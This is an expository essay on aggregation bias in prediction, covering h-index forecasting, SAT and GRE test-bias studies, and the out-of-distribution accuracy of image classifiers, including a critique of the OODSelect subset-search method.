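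*Limited validity of equations to predict the future h index* (2013) tested Acuna's formula on careers in psychology and found that it predicted the future h-index poorly. Its author, Miguel García-Pérez, a psychologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, also told Nature News that simply assuming a researcher will go on publishing and being cited as much as in the past few years did just as well as the formula.

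Besides being simple, García-Pérez's rule uses only the scientist's own record, so it has no pooled slope to misapply and aggregation bias can't arise. Acuna's weights come from thousands of other people's careers and can be wrong for somebody whose stage or field differs from theirs. García-Pérez's rule will still fail for people whose pace changes, and it will be unreliable for someone in year 2, who doesn't yet have a few years of data to extrapolate from.

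Hönekopp and Khan had already found, in a study of 85 cancer researchers, that rates of past achievement predicted success after 2000 better than cumulative measures did, according to a summary of their work in EASE's *Publication success prediction* (2012). The best predictor combined how much a researcher had published with how often other people had cited their average paper. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) points out that over short horizons, simply predicting no change in the h-index is likely to be rather accurate.

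### Sinatra's model of a steady ability

In November 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed a way to describe a scientist without adding anything up. Each paper begins with some potential impact, which is a matter of luck. The scientist's ability, $Q$, then multiplies it:

$$\text{impact of a paper} = Q \times \text{luck}$$

A scientist with a $Q$ above 1 gets more out of the same luck, and one with a $Q$ below 1 gets less. The team found that $Q$ stays about the same throughout a career, so scientists on average become neither better nor worse. Their most influential paper may come at any point.

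The model implies that $Q$ can be estimated by averaging the log impact of a scientist's papers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this average equals log $Q$ plus the average log luck. Averaging over ten papers cuts the spread of the luck term by a factor of √10, or about 3. Williams, in *Predicting Scientific Success* (2016), reported that as few as ten papers are enough to estimate $Q$ and predict future achievements from it.

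$Q$ avoids both problems with Acuna's formula. It is a property of the average paper, so it doesn't grow simply because a career gets longer, and in a sample that mixes career ages, older scientists shouldn't have higher values of $Q$ for that reason alone. The team also used $Q$ to predict the h-index, but that result is less impressive than it sounds, because the h-index accumulates and so looks predictable whatever the method. The stability of $Q$ from one part of a career to the next is better evidence.

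That evidence depends on whose careers the team followed. To test whether an ability stays constant over decades, researchers need scientists who published for decades, and these scientists are more alike than applicants for a first job. Some of this similarity is useful, because when everyone in a sample has a long career, differences in career age have little effect on comparisons between them. Pooling is then a less likely explanation for the result.

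But selecting long careers also depends on the future, because nobody knows in year 3 who will still be publishing in year 20. If scientists whose work gets worse tend to leave, those who stay will seem steadier than scientists in general, and $Q$ will look more permanent than it is when a committee has to decide. The people who leave may also be the easiest to tell apart from the rest, in which case $Q$ might separate ordinary applicants better than it separates those who stay. We can't tell which effect is larger from data only on those who stay. Also, few third-year researchers have written ten papers, so for many of the youngest candidates the estimate of $Q$ would be mostly luck.

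### Career prediction since 2016

Some later researchers still predict the h-index itself. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (2016) reported strong performance at this task and found that the most important input was the author's current h-index, followed by the number of papers and of co-authors. Accumulation would produce these results even if the method had learned nothing about who would do better next.

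In *Career-long data outperforms recent data in predicting the publication success of physicists*, Dantas and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict a different outcome, whether a physicist would soon publish a certain number of new papers with at least that many citations each, for example three papers with at least three citations each. Old papers don't count, so accumulation doesn't inflate the results. Indicators from the whole career predicted this outcome better than indicators from recent years, although the team had expected the opposite, as García-Pérez's rule would suggest.

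This doesn't refute García-Pérez, because the outcomes and methods differ. The mix of ages in the sample might also explain the result. Whole-career totals reveal much more than recent figures about how long somebody has been publishing. If established physicists are more likely than beginners to reach the threshold, the totals would have an advantage in a mixed sample that they might not have among physicists of the same career age.

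*Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) also predicts an outcome other than the h-index. It uses a researcher's co-authorship network to forecast faculty placement, which doesn't accumulate over the years as citations do, though career stage can still affect it.

*Auditing automated research assessment* (Gouveia, Silva and Amancio, 2026) reports the highest accuracy, but its task doesn't involve predicting the future. It used CVs and citation data to work out which level of Brazil's research productivity grant each computer scientist held. The models reached an average AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of the target group higher than a randomly chosen person outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the useful information came from publications, graduate supervision and management roles, while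 several criteria in the official rules made no detectable difference.

Gouveia and colleagues wanted to audit the grant system, so it made sense to predict the committee's decisions from the kind of record the committee saw. But the figure doesn't measure how well a model can predict who will do good work later. Seniority may also explain part of it. Under the rules, the committee judges junior applicants on the past five years and senior ones on the past ten, and people are more likely to supervise students and run institutions as they get older. A model could therefore get many of the comparisons right by recognising who has been around longest. Comparing only researchers who finished their doctorates in the same year would be a harder test.

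## Admission tests and later grades

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have asked whether a prediction that holds for everyone together also holds for each group, mostly in the case of admission tests. A college that predicts grades from test scores normally uses one regression line for all applicants. If that line is wrong for women or Black students, the college will systematically misjudge them.

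### Cleary's rule

The usual check for test bias comes from *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a study of the SAT, an American college admission test. Cleary published it as a journal article in 1968. Under her rule, researchers fit one line predicting grades from test scores for all students, subtract each student's predicted grade from the actual grade, and average these differences within each group. If a group's average is consistently above or below zero, the test is biased for that group. A negative average means that the line overpredicts the group's grades.

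Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed and the test overpredicted Black students' grades, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour.

This definition of bias is narrower than the everyday one. A test can pass even if one group scores much lower than another, as long as that group's later grades are correspondingly lower. The rule also includes no check on whether those grades are fair, so if professors mark a group unfairly, a test that is unfair in the same way will pass.

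*Differential validity* means that the correlation between scores and grades differs between groups. *Differential prediction* means that the lines predicting grades from scores differ between groups, so a common line is wrong for some of them. Either can occur without the other, because a correlation also depends on how much scores and grades vary within each group.

### The SAT and first-year grades

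Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied 223,858 students who entered 171 four-year colleges in 2017. The College Board, which owns the SAT, published the study. The outcome was first-year grade point average (GPA), on a scale from 0 to about 4, with a standard deviation of 0.81. They fitted a separate line for each college, to remove differences in how generously colleges mark, and then averaged each group's errors across colleges.

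The table gives the correlation between SAT scores and first-year GPA among enrolled students, and an estimate of what it would be among everyone who took the test. The last three columns show actual minus predicted GPA, in grade points.

| | Correlation, enrolled students | Correlation, corrected | Error using SAT | Error using school grades | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
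| Women | 0.37 | 0.56 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Asian | 0.33 | 0.55 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Black | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.27 | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

By Cleary's rule, the SAT is biased against women. Among students at the same college with the same score, women's GPAs are on average about 0.28 points higher than men's, a third of a standard deviation. Marini and colleagues call the errors minor, and they mostly are when a college uses both the SAT and school grades. For the SAT alone, I would not call the gap between men and women minor.

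Part of the gap may come from the grades, because men and women choose different subjects and some subjects are marked more harshly. Grade averages therefore aren't directly comparable, so *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* also analyses performance in individual courses.

School grades overpredict Black students' college grades by more than the SAT does, and using both gives the smallest error. A college that dropped the SAT to be fairer to Black applicants would therefore overpredict their grades by more, which would favour them in admission.

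The correlation between SAT scores and grades is a poor guide to the slope of the line predicting grades from scores. On the maths section, the correlation among enrolled students is 0.29 for men and 0.33 for women. Multiplying each correlation by the spread of the group's grades and dividing by the spread of its scores gives nearly equal slopes, about 0.27 and 0.28 grade points per 100 SAT points. The men's correlation is lower mainly because their grades vary more. On the reading and writing section, the correlation is 0.27 for both Asian and white students, but their slopes are about 0.22 and 0.27, because Asian students' grades vary less. These slopes are rough, since the correlations are averages within colleges and the spreads are for all colleges together.

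### Correcting for the applicants a college turned down

Colleges have grades only for the students they enrol, whose test scores vary less than applicants' scores do. This is called range restriction, and it has a standard correction. Let $r$ be the correlation between test scores and grades among enrolled students, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of enrolled students' scores.

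Suppose that the same line, with the same typical error, holds for all applicants. Choose units in which the outcome has a variance of 1 among the admitted. The test then accounts for $r^2$ of that variance and the residuals for $1 - r^2$. Among applicants, the variance of the scores is $u^2$ times as large, so the test contributes $r^2u^2$ while the residuals still contribute $1 - r^2$. The test's share of the total is $r^2u^2/(1 - r^2 + r^2u^2)$, and the square root of this is the corrected correlation:

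$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation among admitted students is 0.30 and the standard deviation of applicants' scores is 1.5 times that of admitted students, then $r'$ is 0.45/√1.1125, or about 0.43. The test accounts for 18% of the variation in the outcome among applicants, compared with 9% among the students the college can observe.

The correction assumes that the line stays straight, with the same typical error, at scores too low for the college to have admitted anyone. It also assumes that the college selected on the test score alone. Marini and colleagues used a version that handles several predictors at once, with everyone in the class of 2017 who took the SAT as the wider group. Their correlation for all students rose from 0.32 to 0.51 after correction. The corrected figure therefore describes a hypothetical college whose applicants vary as much as all test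 takers do, and few real colleges have such varied applicants.

The correction raises the correlation between school and college grades, especially at selective colleges. At colleges that admit fewer than a quarter of applicants, nearly every student did very well at school, and the uncorrected correlation is only 0.22, compared with 0.42 at colleges that admit more than three quarters. The corrected figures are 0.49 and 0.56, so range restriction probably explains most of the apparent weakness of school grades as a predictor at selective colleges.

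Nobody can use a corrected correlation as evidence that one line serves all applicants, though, because the calculation assumes it.

### Selecting on several criteria

Real committees consider more than a test score, and this can change the slope as well as the correlation. Suppose that test scores and research experience are unrelated among applicants, that both follow bell curves, and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. A committee adds the two and admits the top half. Scores and experience then have a correlation of −0.47 among the admitted students, as Weissman (2019) points out in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, because applicants who were weak on one measure got in only if they were strong on the other.

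The test's correlation with performance falls from 0.5 among applicants to 0.27 among admitted students. If test scores, research experience and performance each have a standard deviation of 1 among applicants, the slope also falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The standard correction raises the correlation only to 0.32, because it uses the slope among admitted students as the slope for all applicants. Including research experience in the regression recovers the slope of 0.5, but committees rarely record everything that influenced their decisions.

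Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, similarly simulated admission to physics graduate programmes, with places for 23% of students. The correlation between test scores and later performance could even become negative. This can happen when a committee gives the test more weight than it deserves, because some of the high scorers it admits are so weak in other ways that they do worse than the low scorers it admits. Anyone who studied only the admitted students would see a reversed slope.

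### GRE scores and physics doctorates

These points matter in a dispute about the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate programmes have used for admission. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) analysed 3,962 students who entered 24 physics doctoral programmes between 2000 and 2010. They used logistic regression, which fits a line to the logarithm of the odds of finishing the doctorate, with predictors that included undergraduate GPA, the GRE's quantitative, verbal and physics scores, and the rank of the programme.

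Undergraduate GPA was a statistically significant predictor of completion in all four of the researchers' models, the quantitative test score in two, and the physics and verbal scores in none. The researchers concluded that the test scores predict completion less well than admissions committees assume, and that relying on them keeps women and some minorities out of physics. About a quarter of programmes advertised a minimum physics score of around 700. Women were 20% of American test takers but only 11% of those who scored above that minimum.

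One of Weissman's objections was that Miller and colleagues had blurred the difference between failing to detect a relation and showing that there is none. Their results for separate groups illustrate this. The coefficient for the quantitative score was 0.010 both for all American students and for American men, but only the estimate for all students was precise enough to be significant. For the 402 American women, the coefficient was higher, at 0.017, but its standard error was 0.012. Splitting the sample left too few students in each group to detect the relation, even though the relation was no weaker.

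Another objection was that the tests overlap. Quantitative and physics scores have a correlation of 0.55, so it is hard to separate their contributions in a regression that includes both. Each coefficient becomes less certain, although the sum of the two may be well determined.

In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access..."*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) replied that the overlap was mild by the usual measures. But they also compared models using an index of accuracy with a penalty for extra predictors, and treated models within two points of each other as equally good. The model with undergraduate GPA and no GRE scores was 7.6 points worse than the full model in the sample of all students, but it was the best of those they tried in the much smaller sample of American women.

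The hardest question is whether to include programme rank in the model. Including it means comparing students in programmes of similar standing. If those programmes admit people with low scores because of other strengths, the comparison will understate the value of the test, as in the example with research experience. Miller and colleagues responded by removing rank, and the physics coefficient hardly changed (0.0058, with a standard error of 0.0031). However, they had first subtracted each programme's average score from its students' scores. They were therefore still comparing students within programmes, so removing rank didn't address Weissman's objection.

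Ignoring programmes may also bias the estimate. Highly ranked programmes may give students more money and better supervision, and a pooled analysis would include those benefits in the estimated effect of test scores. The pooled slope is then probably too steep and the slope within programmes too flat.

Range restriction mattered only for the quantitative test, where the middle half of the sample spanned 10 percentile points, compared with 22 for all physicists who took it. On the physics test, the middle half spanned 43 points, compared with 49. A narrow range of scores makes the estimate of a logistic slope less precise, but doesn't in itself flatten the slope.

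I think Weissman is right that the data don't show that the test scores are useless. Miller's own model implies that American women at the 90th percentile on the quantitative test are about 12% more likely to finish than those at the 10th, and men about 9%. An extra point of undergraduate GPA, which the team considered the most robust numerical predictor, adds 14% for women and 12% for men. A programme could accept these results and still reject a strict cutoff because of whom it excludes.

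*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* describes a study of science and engineering doctorates at four flagship state universities in which men who left had a higher average quantitative score (742) than men who finished (723). Almost nobody at these universities had a low score, so the result doesn't show how low scorers would do.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a biomedical programme at Vanderbilt University that collected students' GRE scores but didn't use them for admission. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied students there from underrepresented groups, whose scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile. They found no association between the scores and success in the doctorate. Range restriction can't easily explain that, although one biomedical programme doesn't show whether the same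 is true in physics.

### Students from different backgrounds at elite colleges

Many American colleges made test scores optional around 2020, and several elite ones have since required them again. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 14,620 students from several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among students with the same high school grades, an SAT score 100 points higher was associated with a first-year GPA about 0.17 points higher.

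When the team also compared students of similar background and admission status, the slope fell to 0.105. Among students from the same high school, it was 0.099. More than a third of the original slope therefore came from differences between groups of students. This is a mild case of aggregation bias, because most of the slope remains within groups.

Friedman and colleagues also fitted separate lines for disadvantaged students. Each gap in the table is how much lower the group's GPA is than that of other students with the same SAT score.

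| Group | Slope per 100 points | Slope for other students | Gap at SAT 1300 | Gap at SAT 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged high school | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Low family income | 0.089 | 0.109 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| First in family at college | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| Underrepresented minority | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.110 |

The team concluded that the scores aren't biased against disadvantaged students, since none of these groups does better than other students with the same score. Cleary's rule also counts errors in a group's favour as bias. By her definition, a common line would be biased in favour of minority students, because their line is nearly parallel to the other students' but about 0.1 points lower. The slope is flatter for students who are the first in their family to attend college, and the difference of 0.032 is nearly three standard errors,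 so it probably isn't chance.

However, it may come from the admissions process. Friedman and colleagues note that their comparison of groups is valid if students' unrecorded strengths are related to their scores in the same way in every group. But Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found that elite colleges interpret scores in the context of an applicant's background. If colleges accept lower scores from first-generation applicants who have other strengths, selection could flatten that group's slope more than other students'.

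The results also shouldn't be applied to other colleges. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, a school GPA of 4.0 instead of 3.2 predicted a college GPA less than 0.1 points higher. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth said her own study had found school grades to be the better predictor of college graduation. She had studied a general population of high-school students, before colleges selected among them. Similarly, in Marini's corrected correlations, the SAT predicts better than school grades at the most selective colleges (0.61 against 0.49) and worse at the least selective (0.48 against 0.56).

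### Slope differences that tests for bias miss

A group's average prediction error can be zero even when its line and the common line have different slopes. If the two lines cross at the group's average score, the common line will overpredict on one side of that score and underpredict on the other, and the errors will cancel. Analysts therefore need to compare the slopes directly, but the management researcher Herman Aguinis has argued that standard tests for bias often miss real slope differences.

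A single college can easily miss a real difference between two groups' slopes. Suppose a college has 450 students from a majority group and 50 from a minority. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the typical prediction error is 1, and the true slope is 0.3 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is √(1/450 + 1/50), or about 0.15, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. The college has only about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If selection has also cut the spread of scores by a third, the chance is about 7%.

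Combining colleges makes the sample larger but can hide differences between them. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential prediction generalization in college admissions testing*, compared 257,336 women and 220,433 men in 339 samples to see whether the difference in prediction between women and men varies across samples. They concluded that no single pattern holds at every college. If so, averages like Marini's could hide overprediction at some colleges and underprediction at others.

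### Why the SAT holds up better than the h-index formula

The SAT mainly shows two of the four ways in which a group can differ from the pool, range restriction and different intercepts. The low correlations among enrolled students come largely from range restriction, and the errors by sex and ethnic group seem to be mostly differences in intercept. Some slopes also differ modestly, and these differences may be more common than the usual tests suggest. There is no sign of a reversed slope in the SAT studies, and the apparent reversal among GRE takers came from programmes that had already rejected nearly all the low scorers.

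The h-index formula looked much better on scientists of mixed career ages than on young scientists alone, but first-year college students are nearly all at the same stage. Their grades also start from scratch, whereas a scientist's future h-index includes the current one. A correlation of 0.3 between SAT scores and grades is less impressive than the h-index formula's R² of 0.92 one year ahead, but it reflects only work that students did after the test.

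## Image classifiers tested on new data

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of disease. Developers usually test one on pictures held back from the training data, but a hospital that buys it will use it on pictures of other patients, taken with other machines. Researchers call test data in-distribution (familiar) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (new) otherwise. A buyer often knows only each classifier's accuracy on familiar data and must use that to guess which one will do best on new data.

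### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that a model's accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide to its accuracy on new data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a second test set that other researchers had built by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained to classify satellite images and tested on images from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

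The line is straightest on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory of why a line might appear. Picture two categories as two bell-shaped clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, each with spread $\sigma$, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by a factor $\gamma$. Their centres also move a distance $\beta$ in some random direction, one cloud one way and the other the opposite way. If $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit scale, then

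$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the random movement and the direction that the classifier uses to tell the categories apart. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With 100,000 dimensions, as in the team's simulation, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 0.003. The last term then almost vanishes for every model, and all the models fall on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

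This works only if the change in the data does not depend on the models. The team pointed out that an adversary who knew the models could choose a change after which they would no longer fall on the line.

They also reported exceptions. On slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Even a line that fits very well is unreliable for ranking models with similar accuracy. For the datasets with the closest fit, the team conjectured that each model's accuracy on new data is within one percentage point of the prediction. If so, two models half a point apart on familiar data could easily finish in either order on new data. The R² of 0.996 comes from models that differ in accuracy by much more than that.

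### What the line seemed to show about spurious correlations

A *spurious correlation* is a link that holds in the training data between the right answer and a feature of the pictures that is irrelevant to it. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes a classifier trained on few pictures of cows on beaches that mislabels one as an orca because of the background. A medical classifier might learn to associate a marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

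If models improved mainly by learning such shortcuts, the best models on familiar data should do worse than the others on new data, and the line should slope down. Researchers rarely saw this. In a large 2022 study, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported no case where more accurate models had overfitted to features that don't carry over to new data. Many people concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

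A model can have higher average accuracy on new data and still be worse on some kinds of picture. Suppose that model A recognises 85% of cows anywhere, while model B relies on grass in the background and recognises 95% of cows on grass but only 60% of cows on beaches. If 95% of the familiar photographs show grass and the rest show beaches, B scores 93% and A scores 85%. If 80% of the new photographs show grass and the rest show beaches, B scores 88% and A still scores 85%. B has the higher average on both sets, although it is 25 points less accurate than A on beaches.

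With scientists' careers, part of the pooled slope came from differences between cohorts. Here every classifier faces every picture, so its accuracy on familiar data is the same number whichever slice of the new data it is predicting. If slice $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the new data and has slope $b_k$, the slope for all the new data is

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k\, b_k$$

The pooled slope is therefore a weighted average of the slopes in the slices. A full Simpson's reversal is impossible because the average can't be positive if every slope is negative. But it can be positive when some slopes are negative, and a straight line through the averages doesn't show them.

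### Whole datasets where the line slopes down

Teney, Lin and colleagues showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that the relation can be negative even without splitting the new data. They took ten neural networks, trained on the breast cancer slides and differing only in their random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, higher accuracy on familiar slides often went with lower accuracy on the new hospital's slides. The pattern was clearest when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

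When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, the pattern disappeared. This is closer to the problem with scientists' cohorts, because the groups here are made up of models, and pooling them hid a negative slope within each group. Teney and colleagues argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models. They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, though one of those datasets, a set of birds on swapped backgrounds, is artificial.

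### How OODSelect works

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined datasets where models that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on new data. They searched for the new pictures on which this relationship reverses. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps.

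1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar pictures that it hasn't seen.
2. Run every model on every new picture and record a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The result is a large table with a row for each model and a column for each picture.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ pictures on which accuracy correlates most negatively with accuracy on familiar data.
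4. Calculate the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The third step is hard because the number of possible subsets is astronomical, and the effect of adding a picture depends on which others are already in. The team therefore gave each picture $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and let an optimiser adjust all the weights gradually to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(A_{\text{familiar}},\, A_{\text{new}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

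The first term is the correlation across models when each picture counts according to its weight. The second penalizes choosing more or fewer than $S$ pictures, with strength $\lambda$. This method isn't guaranteed to find the subset with the most negative correlation.

For the fourth step, the team split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose the settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. That last group contained about 360 of the 1,800 chest X-ray models.

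### What the search found

After training on four collections of images, the chest X-ray models classified X-rays from a fifth as normal or abnormal. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 when measured on all 71,433 new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 on all the photographs from a new location and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

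In each dataset, the team also looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table lists these subsets, with correlations from the team's detailed results. For the chest X-rays, these correlations differ somewhat from the −0.60 in the team's plot, although the subset is the same size. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. One dataset consists of online comments rather than pictures.

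| New data | Models | Correlation, all new data | Largest inverted subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Cancer slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
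| Cancer slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT EECS that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". I think that goes too far. With a correlation of −0.46, and assuming normal distributions, whichever of two random models does better on familiar data will still do better on the chest X-ray subset about 35% of the time. The line is therefore misleading for this subset, but the correlation doesn't imply that the best model becomes the worst.

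The subset sizes are also easy to misread. Suppose better models do worse on 10,000 X-rays, and all the models are right about another 45,000. Adding the 45,000 to the subset raises every model's accuracy but doesn't change their order, and the correlation stays almost the same. A subset of 55,000 can therefore have a negative correlation even if better models do worse on only a fraction of it. The correlations don't show how large that fraction is, or how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

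The overall slope is a weighted average, so if the slope is negative on 77% of the X-rays and positive overall, the slope on the other 23% must be more than four times the overall slope, at least when accuracy is in ordinary percentages. OODSelect finds such a large subset with a negative slope partly by leaving out the X-rays on which better models gain the most.

### Hard pictures, odd models and wrong labels

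Random subsets of the same sizes had roughly the same correlation as the full dataset, except when they were very small. So using fewer images isn't enough to reverse the correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether the search just collects the hardest pictures. They took the pictures that most models got wrong and found correlations that were mostly near zero or positive. This check is convincing for the chest X-rays, where the 55,000 hardest had a correlation of 0.84, but not for hospital 5's cancer slides. The 2,500 hardest slides had a correlation of −0.48 and a rank correlation of −0.74, while the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had a rank correlation of +0.26.

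The team said that using rank correlations did not change its conclusions. That is true of the chest X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive in two of the table's seven rows. In those two datasets, a few unusual models probably make the ordinary correlation negative, and a buyer who chose the higher-scoring model would still tend to choose well. One of the two is PACS, the source of the 6% in the quotation. Its correlation of −0.30 also has a standard error of 0.17, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

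Models with similar designs tend to make similar mistakes, and a random split might put similar models on both sides. The team therefore repeated the search, keeping each design family entirely on one side. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions still held. Although the search selected subsets of each size separately, subsets of different sizes overlapped much more than random ones would.

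Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "abnormal", a good model will classify it as healthy and lose a point, while a poor one may wrongly classify it as abnormal and gain a point. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Deconstructing Distributions* that mislabelled pictures naturally have this inverse relation. They also describe a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that contains a football. Only the stronger models detect the ball, which leads them away from the expected answer without any shortcut being involved.

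Kaplun and colleagues had done a similar search on small photographs of ten kinds of object. As a rough filter for bad labels, they first kept only the pictures that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, labelled correctly after further training. Then they chose the 100 pictures in each category on which accuracy fell most as models improved. As accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 pictures fell by about 20 points. Filtering for wrong labels therefore does not always remove inverse subsets.

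Comparing OODSelect's subsets with the most misclassified pictures is a weaker safeguard than such a filter, because a mislabeled picture that only good models classify correctly won't be among those that nearly every model is marked wrong on. The consistency of the subsets wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a search that picked out wrong labels would pick out the same ones each time. Most of the 55,000 X-rays surely aren't mislabeled, but wrong labels could contribute to the negative slope.

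Wrong labels in the training data can also affect the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images with an artificial link between region and label. The correlation turned negative when the training data also had many wrong labels and the models memorised them. It stayed positive with clean labels, even though the artificial link was still there. A negative correlation alone therefore does not prove that a shortcut is the whole cause.

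### Objections to the search

The most obvious objection to OODSelect is that anyone who searches thousands of pictures for an inverse relation will find one, just as checking many slices produces false alarms. In Miller's theory, the line depends on the new data being chosen independently of the models, but OODSelect uses the models to choose its data.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a large inverse subset need not exist, and that a subset found by chance using some models wouldn't keep its negative correlation on others. This is a good answer to the objection about chance, because the results on held-out models show that certain pictures are harder for models that do better on familiar data. But the held-out models come from the same population as the ones used in the search, and the pictures are still the worst the search could find. The result shows that such pictures exist, but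 not how often a subset chosen for some other reason will consist mostly of them.

Many of the subsets are also hard to describe. The wildlife subset is a partial exception, since the selected photographs include half-hidden animals and infrared shots, while those left out tend to show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight, as in the training data. The team also asked AI models to describe what set the selected pictures apart, but called the results inconsistent, with suggestions for the PACS sketches that included "extreme weather conditions".

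For the chest X-rays, the team could use medical records. The share of patients with an abnormality was almost the same in the subset as in the full set, so the subset isn't just healthy people. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61% in the full set. The team concluded that models which improved overall did worse on patients with these conditions. The difference is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an X-ray from such a patient has about an 86% chance of being in the subset, compared with 77% for X-rays overall. Measuring accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions would be a more direct test.

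The researchers reply that models can use features that people can't see. For example, AI systems can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody knows how. The researchers also say that people who build ordinary benchmarks choose new data by hospital or location without explaining which spurious correlations the data contain. Both points are fair, and a failure can be real even if nobody can describe it. But a hospital can't set aside the affected patients for extra checks if it can't recognise them.

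The third objection comes from the team's own experiment with vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can classify pictures without training on the specific task. These models' correlations were strongly positive on OODSelect's subsets. The weakest correlation was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for the cancer slides.

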